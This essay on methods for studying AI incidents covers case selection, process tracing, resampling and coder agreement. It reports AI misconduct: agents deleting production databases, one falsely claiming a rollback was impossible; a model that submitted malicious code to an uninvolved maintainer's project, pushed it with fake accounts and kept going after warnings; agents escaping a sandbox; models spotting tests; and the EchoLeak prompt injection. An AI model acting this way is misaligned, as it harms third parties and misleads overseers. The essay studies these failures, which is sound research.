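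Researchers can easily declare saturation too early. If one deletion in ten came about in an unusual way, a random sample of eight deletions would include no such case 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and studying more would seem unlikely to reveal anything new. Incident collections increase this risk because their sources may keep supplying the kind of case that journalists already know how to write about.

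### Seven kinds of case

Eisenhardt's method suits a researcher who doesn't yet have a theory. Seawright and Gerring also write for researchers who have a theory and want to check it. They define seven types of case, each by its position in the wider population. Incident collections can supply some types much more easily than others.

| Type | Which case to choose | What it is for | Can an incident collection supply it? |
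|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | One that an existing theory predicts well | Checking whether the supposed mechanism operates | Partly: it may be typical of the records but not of all failures |
| Diverse | Two or more that span the range of a condition or outcome | Covering the main variants | Yes for kinds of failure, no for successes |
| Extreme | One far from the average on a single feature | Looking for new ideas | Yes, because severe harm attracts coverage |
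| Deviant | One that a theory predicts badly | Finding missing causes, or refuting a claim that something always holds | Only failures despite safeguards, not safe use without them |
| Influential | One that could change the overall result by itself | Checking the data behind a result | Yes |
| Most similar | Two that are alike except for the suspected cause | Isolating that cause | Only for comparisons among failures |
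| Most different | Two that share only the suspected cause and the outcome | Ruling out other conditions as necessary | Yes |

An extreme case is unusual compared with the average, while a deviant case is unusual given what a theory predicts. People often confuse the two. Seawright and Gerring illustrate the difference with wealth and democracy. In 1995, the average country scored 2.76 for democracy on a scale from −10 to +10, with a standard deviation of 6.92. Saudi Arabia and Qatar were the most extreme cases because they scored −10, or 1.84 standard deviations below average. Singapore was deviant because it was much less democratic than a model based on wealth predicted. Among AI incidents, a fatal robotaxi crash is extreme, while an agent deleting a file is deviant if it supposedly had no deletion rights, even if only one file was lost.

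If a study relies on a count, the cases that most affect the total are worth reading first. For example, two composite records dominated the chatbot self-harm count, so a mistake in either would have changed the total far more than mistakes in the other ten records.

Seawright and Gerring acknowledge that these types all require some knowledge of the population. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* calls this "a big assumption" for many topics in political science. It is a bigger one for AI incidents, because a researcher can say which recorded deletion was the most severe but not how it compares with unreported deletions.

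The case against random selection is also less settled than the five-case simulation suggests. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* used simulations to compare how well nine methods helped to estimate causal effects, and found that simple random sampling, influential cases and diverse cases generally did best. But a researcher who doesn't yet know which conditions matter has no effect to estimate, and can learn more from a case chosen to answer an open question. When several cases are equally useful, it is sensible to choose among them at random, which Seawright and Gerring recommend within categories.

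### Is this cherry-picking?

Choosing cases because they help develop a theory can be cherry-picking. Suppose the instructions were vague in 20 of 40 deletions. A researcher who believes vague instructions cause deletions picks eight to study, all from those 20. A random draw would produce eight such cases about once in 600 tries, so the result looks impressive to anyone who doesn't know about the 32 deletions left out.

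Researchers usually defend theoretical sampling by saying that its purpose is to build a theory, not to estimate how common anything is. Eight cases can show how a vague instruction led an agent to issue a destructive command, even if this rarely happens. This defense is good if readers can see how the researcher chose the cases. The researcher should write down the selection rule before reading any case closely, and date every later change to it. A list of the rejected cases, with a reason for each, would have immediately shown readers the 32 missing cases.

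The researcher also has to look for cases that would contradict the theory. Eisenhardt warns that people sometimes drop contrary evidence without noticing. One remedy is to keep a team member away from the cases to act as devil's advocate. In an incident study, that person could search for deletions that happened after precise instructions.

The defense fails when the conclusions go beyond the design. A paper that studies eight chosen incidents and reports that "most" agent failures involve weak oversight has estimated a frequency after all. A researcher may also start by exploring and then claim to have tested the resulting hypothesis. Seawright and Gerring consider such shifts normal and offer three honest ways to handle them: say that the early work was exploratory, redesign the study around the new hypothesis, or drop the parts that are no longer relevant to that hypothesis.

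It is harder to notice when a definition has been stretched to fit the cases. Eisenhardt discusses why cases in such studies seem to fit the theory surprisingly well. Part of the answer is that the analysis aims for fit, and that defining an idea more abstractly can change how many cases show it. Adjusting definitions to improve fit is legitimate while the theory is still forming, but it makes a good fit weak evidence, which is another reason to follow Dion's advice and define conditions tightly.

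These safeguards also cannot make up for cases missing from the collection. If no collection records the destructive commands that reviewers stopped, even an honest search will find none, and the researcher may mistake their absence for support for the theory.

### Who answers for AI harm

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, show how a study can select from an incident collection and limit its claims. They studied how companies and the public respond after AI causes harm. Their March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They first sorted every incident by who had been harmed, and by whether the developer and the deployer were known and were the same organization. They then selected the 48 incidents with at least one report that editors had tagged as a response, and read all 638 reports on them. Finally, they grouped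 similar incidents and asked why some had drawn a response and others had not.

Richards and colleagues had to read the reports because the database's "response" tag was unreliable. The database defines a response as a public, official statement by an organization allegedly responsible for an incident, but 97% of the 163 tagged reports didn't meet that definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, which the researchers would have counted as evidence of corporate accountability if they had trusted the tag. Others quoted a company that had answered a journalist's question, often by blaming someone else.

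Richards and colleagues say the database is not representative and that they avoid claims about all incidents. They also decline to use the number of reports as a measure of public attention. One prolific submitter described to them stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

Even so, the evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that having identifiable responsible parties does not correlate with better accountability. The developer and deployer were the same organization in 16 of the 48 incidents with responses (33%), compared with 45% of all incidents. At the overall rate, about 22 would be expected, and a gap of that size would occur by chance more than 10% of the time. The response tag also mixes corporate statements with public outrage.

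A comparison between two Microsoft incidents is more suggestive. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an official investigation within a month of harming another organization. Richards and colleagues rightly call their evidence on this point tentative, since two incidents at one company can differ in many ways besides the victim.

### Eight places for coding-agent deletions

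Suppose a researcher wants to know when an AI coding agent causes a loss that its operator cannot reverse. The researcher could choose two incidents for each cell of a two-by-two grid. The columns show whether the loss was permanent (harm) or someone reversed or prevented it (near harm), and the rows show whether the agent needed a person's approval before it could delete anything. Eisenhardt describes a study of closing ceremonies at dying organizations that used a similar plan. Its eight organizations covered four categories (private or public, dependent or independent), and having more than one case per category let the researchers see whether a finding repeated itself.

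Choosing cases by whether they had an approval step treats approval as an independent variable. Eisenhardt writes that multi-case theory building rarely, if ever, selects cases by their independent variables, because this assumes that the researcher already knows what they are. Approval is therefore only a first guess, and the researcher should be willing to replace it. The grid can show how a loss got past an approval step, and what saved the data when there was no such step. It can't show whether approval prevents permanent loss, because the researcher picks two incidents for every cell. Half the cases with approval and half the cases without it will therefore end in permanent loss, whether or not approval helps.

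Researchers might write a selection rule that covers any deletion on a live system since July 2025 that the operator has described, and gives priority to the cases with the best evidence about permissions. Four records in the AI Incident Database are obvious candidates.

| Incident | Loss as recorded | What happened to the data | Was approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1152, Replit | "Permanent data loss" (OECD) | Recovered | By instruction only |
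| 1424, DataTalks.Club (Grigorev) | 2.5 years of data (OECD) | Restored in about 24 hours | Unclear |
| 1469, PocketOS | "Significant data loss" (OECD) | Eventually recovered | No sign of it |
| 1178, Gemini command-line tool | User files deleted (AI Incident Database) | To be established | To be established |

The data was recovered in all three of the best-documented deletions. Anyone who relied on the OECD monitor's summaries would have built a theory of permanent loss on these three cases. Early reporting doesn't fully explain the error, because the OECD entry on Grigorev's deletion is dated March 7, about a week after the recovery.

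The rule also has to say whose help counts in reversing a loss. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explains that recovery depended on help from Amazon's cloud service, which required upgrading to a support plan that added 10% to the bill. In the Replit incident, Nolan's report credits Lemkin with the recovery, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. It seems best to count any successful recovery as a reversal and to note separately who achieved it, since that may be part of the explanation.

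| | Permanent loss | Loss reversed or prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Approval not enforced | Possibly Gemini; one place empty | Replit; PocketOS |
| Approval enforced | Both places empty | Possibly DataTalks.Club; one place empty |

In the Replit case, the agent's false claim about the rollback delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database. A less persistent user might have believed the claim and given up, so an agent can make a reversible loss permanent by misinforming its operator.

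The PocketOS incident is useful for studying the cloud provider's role in a failure. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the provider, Railway, let the request that deleted the database also wipe the backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blames both the agent and Railway's interface. The Verge cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot itself, so the researcher should check them against access logs.

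The DataTalks.Club case could show how approval fails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, an outdated state file, Terraform's list of the infrastructure it manages, was restored, and a command to destroy that infrastructure then "was allowed to run". The case belongs in the upper row if the agent ran the command without asking, and in the lower row if Grigorev approved it. If he did approve it, the approval step may have failed because the prompt did not make clear how much the command would delete. The Gemini case is worth checking because there may be no provider with a spare copy of files on a user's own computer.

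The empty cells in the grid are hard to fill for different reasons. Prevented losses with approval enforced are probably very common, since a person only has to read a command and click "no". But nobody reports them, and the AI Incident Database would hardly ever accept them under its near-harm rule, so a researcher would have to get session logs from a company or interview developers. Permanent losses with approval enforced may be rare, or they may go unreported because the operators who approved the command blame themselves. Permanent losses without approval probably happen most to hobbyists with no backups, and these seldom make the news. Developer forums and the public bug trackers of coding tools are better places to look for both kinds of permanent loss. The published grid should still show any cells that remain empty.

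The records so far suggest that recovering deleted data depends less on approval than on whether someone keeps a copy that the agent cannot delete. The most useful case to study next would be a deletion that contradicts this, where such a copy existed but the operator still lost the data, perhaps because the copy was months old or because the agent had said that recovery was impossible.

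## Reconstructing the causes of a single incident

A researcher can place a deletion in that grid knowing only whether the data was recovered and whether someone had to approve the command. To explain the deletion, the researcher must also find out what led to the command and why nothing stopped it. An attack during a safety test in July 2026 shows how to do this, because two organizations investigated it with access to the full transcripts.

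### A timeline with two dates for each fact

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for software the target might use. It chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model posted reassurances and tried to add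 it again. The maintainer never approved the code, and the run ended when the model reached its token limit, a cap on how much text it could process.

The order of events narrows the possible explanations. The permitted methods failed before the attack began, so a blocked task may have contributed to it. The developer's warning came too late to be a cause. Because a token limit ended the run, there is no reason to think the model would have stopped by itself.

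Each entry in a timeline needs a second date, for when the investigators learned the fact.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What investigators knew |
|---|---|---|
| July 25–28 | Models act against real people and organizations | On July 28, AISI's security team notices unusual data transfers |
| August 4 | AISI publishes its first report | It is uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real |
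| October 23 | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses | In replays, the model often attacks even where it answers, if asked, that a real person would be harmed |

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the date of detection, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the accompanying technical paper on the early uncertainty, and AISI (2026) summarizes the later investigation.

Explanations need dates too, because they can be revised. On July 30, Anthropic described the three hacks it had found in its own tests as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently mistaken their targets for part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their situation, in a September assessment. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated. A researcher who relied on an article from early August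 would have only the withdrawn explanation.

Investigators also know the outcome, which distorts their view of what people could have foreseen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about events such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and Fischhoff told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending. People rated the ending they had heard as more likely than people who had heard none did, and hearing it changed which facts they considered relevant. They were largely unaware of this effect and overestimated how likely the ending would have seemed to them if they hadn't been told it.

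Hindsight can make a danger look more obvious than it was. After a deletion, an access token with broad rights looks dangerous, even if the day before it was one of dozens that had never caused trouble. To limit this bias, the investigator can write down what each person could see at each decision, then show the record, without its ending, to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome. Anthropic did something similar when it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs from an incident, without what came before. The copies were much more likely than the model in the incident to read the outputs as signs of a real system rather than a simulation. The clues were therefore recognizable without hindsight, although the copies also lacked the history that might have made a simulation seem plausible.

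### Testing rival explanations

It is still unclear, for example, whether Grigorev approved the DataTalks.Club deletion. Before collecting more evidence, an investigator should write down the rival explanations and note what each one predicts that the others do not. Political scientists call this process tracing. They treat a case as a chain of events and look for the traces those events would have left if each explanation were true.

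The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the two main tests. A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. An explanation that fails is nearly ruled out, but one that passes gains little support. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence that would be hard to explain otherwise. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly, because many true explanations leave no such evidence.

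Both tests follow from one rule. The odds of an explanation H given evidence E equal its odds before that evidence, multiplied by P(E | H) / P(E | not H). Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the operator of a coding agent approved a deletion.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance of finding it if the operator approved | Chance if not | Probability of approval if found | Probability if not found |
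|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: the tool's settings required approval | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun: a message that night about having clicked "approve" | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change our confidence in the hypothesis, however striking the evidence looks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full report of AISI's October study, describes the model misusing evidence of this kind. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but human developers who use such tools have the same file.

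Investigators can also count the same evidence twice. Five articles that quote the same social media post amount to one piece of evidence, so multiplying five likelihood ratios, one for each article, would make investigators overconfident.

Two explanations of an incident can both be true. The AISI incident could have required both an open internet connection and poor reasoning by the model, so evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

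### What news reports leave out

News reports can usually establish what happened and who was hurt, but they rarely contain the evidence these tests need. Two crashes of the same self-driving car may look identical in the press even if unexpected braking caused one and a misread stop sign caused the other. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out three kinds of factor to consider, and the records needed to judge them: system factors, contextual factors, and cognitive errors. In its account, the first two lead to the cognitive errors, which are the causes closest to the incident.

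| Factor | What it covers | A question about the AISI incident | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code connecting the model to its tools | Did training favor finishing tasks over weighing evidence correctly? | Training documentation, change logs, access to the model |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the available information | Did the instructions leave a permitted way to finish? | Full prompts, test settings, tool permissions and errors |
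| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Did the model misread signs that the maintainer was real? | Reasoning text, responses and actions |

Context mattered in AISI's tests. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for some of the challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of ten runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route.

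"Cognitive" here describes visible flaws in what an agent does, and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. The reasoning text that many models produce before acting is often the best evidence of such flaws, but it does not always match the process that produced the action.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that public information can be too limited to explain why a model failed. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories establish that the software failed to filter the email and the reply, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Better labeling of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second. An investigator would need the model's inputs and reasoning text to tell which occurred.

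Those records may no longer exist. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a policy violation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. Someone who first hears of an incident from a lawsuit six months later could easily be too late to get them. Even complete logs of one session can omit the cause, for example if the user gave the agent a permission in an earlier session. The paper therefore recommends keeping records of the tools as well, including their state before, during and after the agent used them.

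### How a framework shapes the causes it finds

A framework helps investigators remember what to check, but it can also determine what they find. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel (2009) examined the accident models behind eight investigation manuals. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organization and information, and all assumed that causes combine in a complex but linear sequence. Lundberg and his colleagues concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and called this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Those causes then tend to become the list of things to fix. Because the study analyzed manuals, it is better evidence of what investigators are told to look for than of how much their findings would change under another model.

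The agent framework has a gap of this kind. It was inspired by an aviation system with separate levels for supervision and organizational influences, but its own three categories center on the agent. An investigator who filled in only those categories for PocketOS would record an access token with excessive rights as a contextual factor, but would have no prompt to ask why the company hadn't known what the token allowed or whose job it was to check.

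The October studies of the AISI incident also looked for only one type of cause. Järviniemi and colleagues say they consider only how failures of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended) contributed, and that AISI handled security in separate work, so the causes they report are flaws in the model. But Anthropic believes its own three earlier incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is an equally good causal explanation, and it points to a much simpler remedy. One way to guard against a one-sided account is to write it twice, once around the model's behavior and once around the decisions of the organization running it, and then see which facts appear in only one version.

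### Rerunning an incident with one factor changed

Investigators of an AI incident can sometimes restart the model from a point in the transcript, change one thing and see how the model responds. Anthropic calls this resampling. Plane crash investigators can't rerun a flight with the same crew in the same weather.

When a transcript outgrows what a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Another AI system simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked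 the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behavior didn't change. In another test, the researchers kept all 16 clarifications and added a section that told the model not to attack.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
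| The model mistook a real person for part of the test | The attack stops when the summary makes clear that the maintainer is real | It continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications |
| Nothing explicitly ruled out this target | The attack stops when the summary forbids it | It continued in only 3 of 25 runs |
| The model's reasoning was biased toward finishing the task | Its bad arguments mostly favor continuing | All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument favored it |

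The explanation that this was a simple mistake about the target therefore fails a hoop test. The fall from 25 attacks to 3 under the ban is more useful for explaining the incident than the three remaining attacks, which Järviniemi and colleagues emphasize and which are worrying. The difference is very large even though, with so few runs, the true attack rate could be as low as about 89% without the ban or as high as about 31% with it. The replays don't show whether the ban would have worked without the clarifications. The ban would also be hard to use as a general safeguard, because nobody can list every uninvolved person in advance.

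The evidence for biased reasoning is weaker than it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", partly because the bad arguments always supported the conclusion that let the model continue. But a model that had learned to expect simulated targets in security tests would make errors in the same direction. The researchers also knew that the maintainer was real, so they could easily have overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion. Their further evidence is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, which makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation. A more decisive replay would give the model a reason to prefer a real target, for instance a task that counts only if the target is real. A model engaged in motivated reasoning would then lean toward concluding that the target is real, while one with a learned expectation would still conclude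 that it is simulated.

Anthropic's replays of its own incidents show that the same change can affect models differently. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous, and then the model stopped. An older model, Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A theory that attributed both incidents to confusion about simulations would be wrong about Opus 4.7.

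Models' answers in these studies also depend on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked in conditions where they had answered yes. When they asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior. Investigators who question a model should therefore vary the wording and report every version.

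### Why a replay is not the original event

The replays differed from the July run in several ways. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, which Järviniemi and colleagues replaced with neutral language in every version. Each replay also began after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and prepared the code, so the result shows how hard the attack was to stop but not what started it. The starting point may matter a great deal, because XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

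A model may also notice that it is in a replay. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the replays. Mythos 5 wrongly called its target simulated in July, but the same statement is true in a replay, which makes an attack there harder to interpret.

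Awareness of being tested also complicates the comparison with newer models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs in the 100 scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, tried in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test. Both explanations predict fewer attacks in a simulation, so the drop gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

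The design of a replay can matter as much as the model. In Anthropic's simulation of a different Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. In AISI's scenarios, the same models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or less. The two studies measured different actions in different situations, so neither figure is a general rate of misbehavior for these models.

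Chance also makes a single incident hard to explain. One of Anthropic's internal research models broke into other organizations' systems, realized that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck rather than evidence that the realization reliably stops this model. Bad outcomes can be partly luck too. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and an explanation of those nine that applies just as well to the other 34 is incomplete. Researchers can use replays to estimate how likely an outcome was from a given point, but not to determine why the original run turned out as it did.

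Most people who study incidents cannot run replays. They would need the transcript, the exact version of the model, its settings and the surrounding software. A company may also retire the model before an investigation starts.

### What voluntary investigations leave unanswered

The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was well documented for an AI incident. The Record reports that OpenAI confirmed its models had escaped a sandbox and broken into production systems. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration.

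An inquiry with that scope can explain how hundreds of agents came to coordinate. It is less suited to explaining why the sandbox had a way out, whether staff had seen earlier warnings, or which training decisions made the behavior more likely. OpenAI can investigate those questions itself, but then outsiders have to rely on evidence chosen by the company under investigation. EU rules did not require an independent investigation of the breach. Without the record-keeping rules that GovAI recommends, a later investigator may not be able to tell whether a warning never existed or someone deleted it.

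Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favored reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which trained the model, found examples of biased reasoning in training transcripts. If training had directly rewarded this habit, its rate should have risen as training went on, but it did not. This is a good hoop test, and the suspected explanation seems to fail it, at least in its simplest form, though only Anthropic has run the test. Anthropic also found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, but it could not identify a single root cause.

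Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its test incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. These terms would let an outsider check claims about training and internal decisions, but they apply only because Anthropic agreed to them. For most incidents in a public collection, no one has comparable access, and an honest reconstruction often leaves two or three explanations that fit the evidence, each listed with the record that would rule it out.

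## Comparing causes across incidents

Reconstructing an incident can show why one agent attacked a project or deleted a database. To find out whether the same conditions recur, a researcher has to describe many incidents in the same terms. Ragin points out in *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research* that it is difficult to keep track of N(N − 1)/2 pairs of cases, and just 24 incidents make 276 pairs, too many to compare from memory. Researchers therefore answer a fixed set of questions about each incident and record the answers in a table, with a row for each incident and a column for each condition.

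### Writing and testing the codes

A codebook defines each code and explains what counts, what doesn't, and how to handle borderline cases. It also has to state how much evidence is needed to apply a code, because public accounts often leave the cause open. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) classifies incidents in the AI Incident Database by the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. Reports nearly always revealed the goal and often the technology, but experts had to infer the cause. The cause labels therefore mean "potential" or "likely" causes, and anyone who reuses them should treat them that way.

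*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) avoids much of this guesswork by including only incidents with a documented root cause analysis. It sorts 150 incidents in systems with two or more interacting AI components into 23 failure modes, such as an endless loop of retries. However, organizations that investigate their failures may fail in different ways from those that don't.

When the sources don't mention a condition, the right code is "unknown", not "no". Suppose six of 12 deletions followed a vague instruction, two followed a precise one, and the instructions for the other four haven't been published. The share with vague instructions is then between 50% and 83%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recommends reporting bounds of this kind, and warns that coding every unclear case as zero can make coders agree more while making the data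 less valid.

Coders should test the codebook on some of the incidents before applying it to all of them. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers classified 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They separately coded two rounds of 50, discussing each round afterward, then continued in rounds of 100, resolving disagreements as they went. Revising the codebook can greatly improve agreement. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, agreement among three coders rose from about .27 to .64 (1 is perfect agreement) after they received clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and guidance on mixed cases.

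Failures and non-failures also need equally good sources. Suppose half the sessions in each group began with a vague instruction. Among the sessions that did, coders notice it in 90% of the failures, because a postmortem quotes it, but in only 40% of the non-failures. Vague instructions would then appear in 45% of all failures and 20% of all non-failures, an odds ratio of 3.3, even though they made no difference. It is safer to code both groups from the same kind of document, such as session logs, and to hide the outcome from the coders where possible.

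### Measuring agreement between coders

The percentage of cases on which two coders agree can be misleading, because they would agree on many cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders agree on 90 of 100 incidents. If each says "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is .80. If each says "yes" only 10% of the time, chance agreement is .1² + .9² = 82% and kappa is only .44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works for more than two coders as well. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions when alpha is above .80 and only tentative ones when it is between .67 and .80.

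Rare codes can therefore have a low alpha even when coders seldom disagree. In four of the 14 classification tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts in each of these tasks, yet alpha was below .45. A study should report both percent agreement and alpha for each code, since an average over all codes can hide one with low reliability.

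Coding errors also make real relationships look weaker. If a condition is present in 75% of failures and 25% of non-failures, the odds ratio is 9. If coders get one case in five wrong in both groups, they will record 65% and 35%, and the odds ratio will fall to about 3.4. High agreement between coders doesn't rule out such errors, because two coders who read the same mistaken article will probably make the same mistake.

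### Four classifications of AI failures

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) and *How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) are two of the main attempts to classify the causes of AI incidents, but both date from before agents were common. More recently, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers incidents involving children, and *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) covers failures of AI agents.

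| Study | Sample | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | 283 AIAAIC cases from 2012 to 2021, filtered from over 800 | Authors split up the cases, tagged them and revised the tags in meetings | Four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, post-deployment failures and communication failures |
| Zhan and colleagues | 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023 | Computer-assisted grounded theory, which derives categories from the data | Six failure modes and four propositions linking them to AI tasks |
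| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 incidents involving minors, 86% from the OECD monitor | Two people coded the incidents, gave each one main failure mode, and settled disagreements | 59% human, organizational or deployment failures; 22% misuse; 15% technical failures |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 failures of AI agents | Language models extracted features, fixed rules assigned a primary layer and any secondary ones, and the first author settled disagreements | 84% primarily in the control of a single agent; 82% with at least one secondary layer |

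Raji and colleagues wanted to show that many AI products don't work, and a taxonomy was enough for that. It separates tasks that no AI could do, such as detecting criminality from a face, from fixable engineering mistakes. But they left out failures in the surrounding infrastructure and environment, so their categories can't show how much those contributed. Their description of the method also includes no measure of agreement on how failures were classified.

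Zhan and colleagues came closest to a theory. Their six failure modes are artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment, and they propose links between these modes and the kind of task the AI performs. Other researchers can test these links on new incidents. But the sample contains only failures, so it can't show whether, for example, hiring tools produce biased results more often per use than chatbots do.

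Jiao and colleagues' main result depends partly on their rule of assigning each incident a single failure mode. In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They count this as a technical failure, although they attribute its severity to an escalation procedure that didn't require anyone to confirm the alert. In another incident, Snapchat's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues describe this as primarily a deployment failure, but another coder might reasonably blame the model or its filters.

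Jiao and colleagues' coders reached an agreement score (alpha) of .73 for kinds of harm but only .67 for failure modes, measured on 150 incidents before they settled disagreements. They had particular trouble separating violations of contextual norms (398 incidents) from breaches of governance rules (227). Both modes belong to the same broad group, so confusing them would change the ranking of individual modes but not the group's 59% total. Jiao and colleagues treat all findings about failure modes as provisional. They use "pathway" from failure to harm to mean only that the two codes appear in the same incident, so their study provides a taxonomy and counts.

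Telukunta and colleagues allow more than one code per incident. They use four layers: the control of a single agent, the interaction of several agents, human supervision, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. An incident's primary code is the earliest layer at which a working control would have stopped the failure, and secondary codes record the other layers involved. They acknowledge that this rule pushes incidents toward the first layer. Their argument that agent failures usually involve several layers therefore rests on the secondary codes, which are the least reliable part of the data. When a second company's model applied the same prompt, on average only about a sixth (.173) of the secondary codes that either model assigned were assigned by both.

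The study's higher agreement figure, a kappa of .83, is for two differently worded prompts given to the same model. Agreement between the two companies' models was .643, and most of their disagreements were about whether a case belonged in the study. Resolving these disagreements increased the sample from 50 incidents to 62.

Even if the codes were reliable, the 82% figure would not show that weak supervision or operations cause failures, because it has no comparison group. Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 publicly described deployments, from sources such as case studies and engineering blogs, and all 35 fell in the lowest maturity band. Weak controls may therefore be just as common in deployments with no known failures. The comparison is rough because they counted undocumented controls as missing, but it gives a reason to doubt that these weaknesses distinguish failures from successes.

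A taxonomy is useful groundwork. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that analyzing incidents as a population requires a common taxonomy. But a theory must also explain which conditions make a failure more likely, and why.

### What changes when language models do the coding

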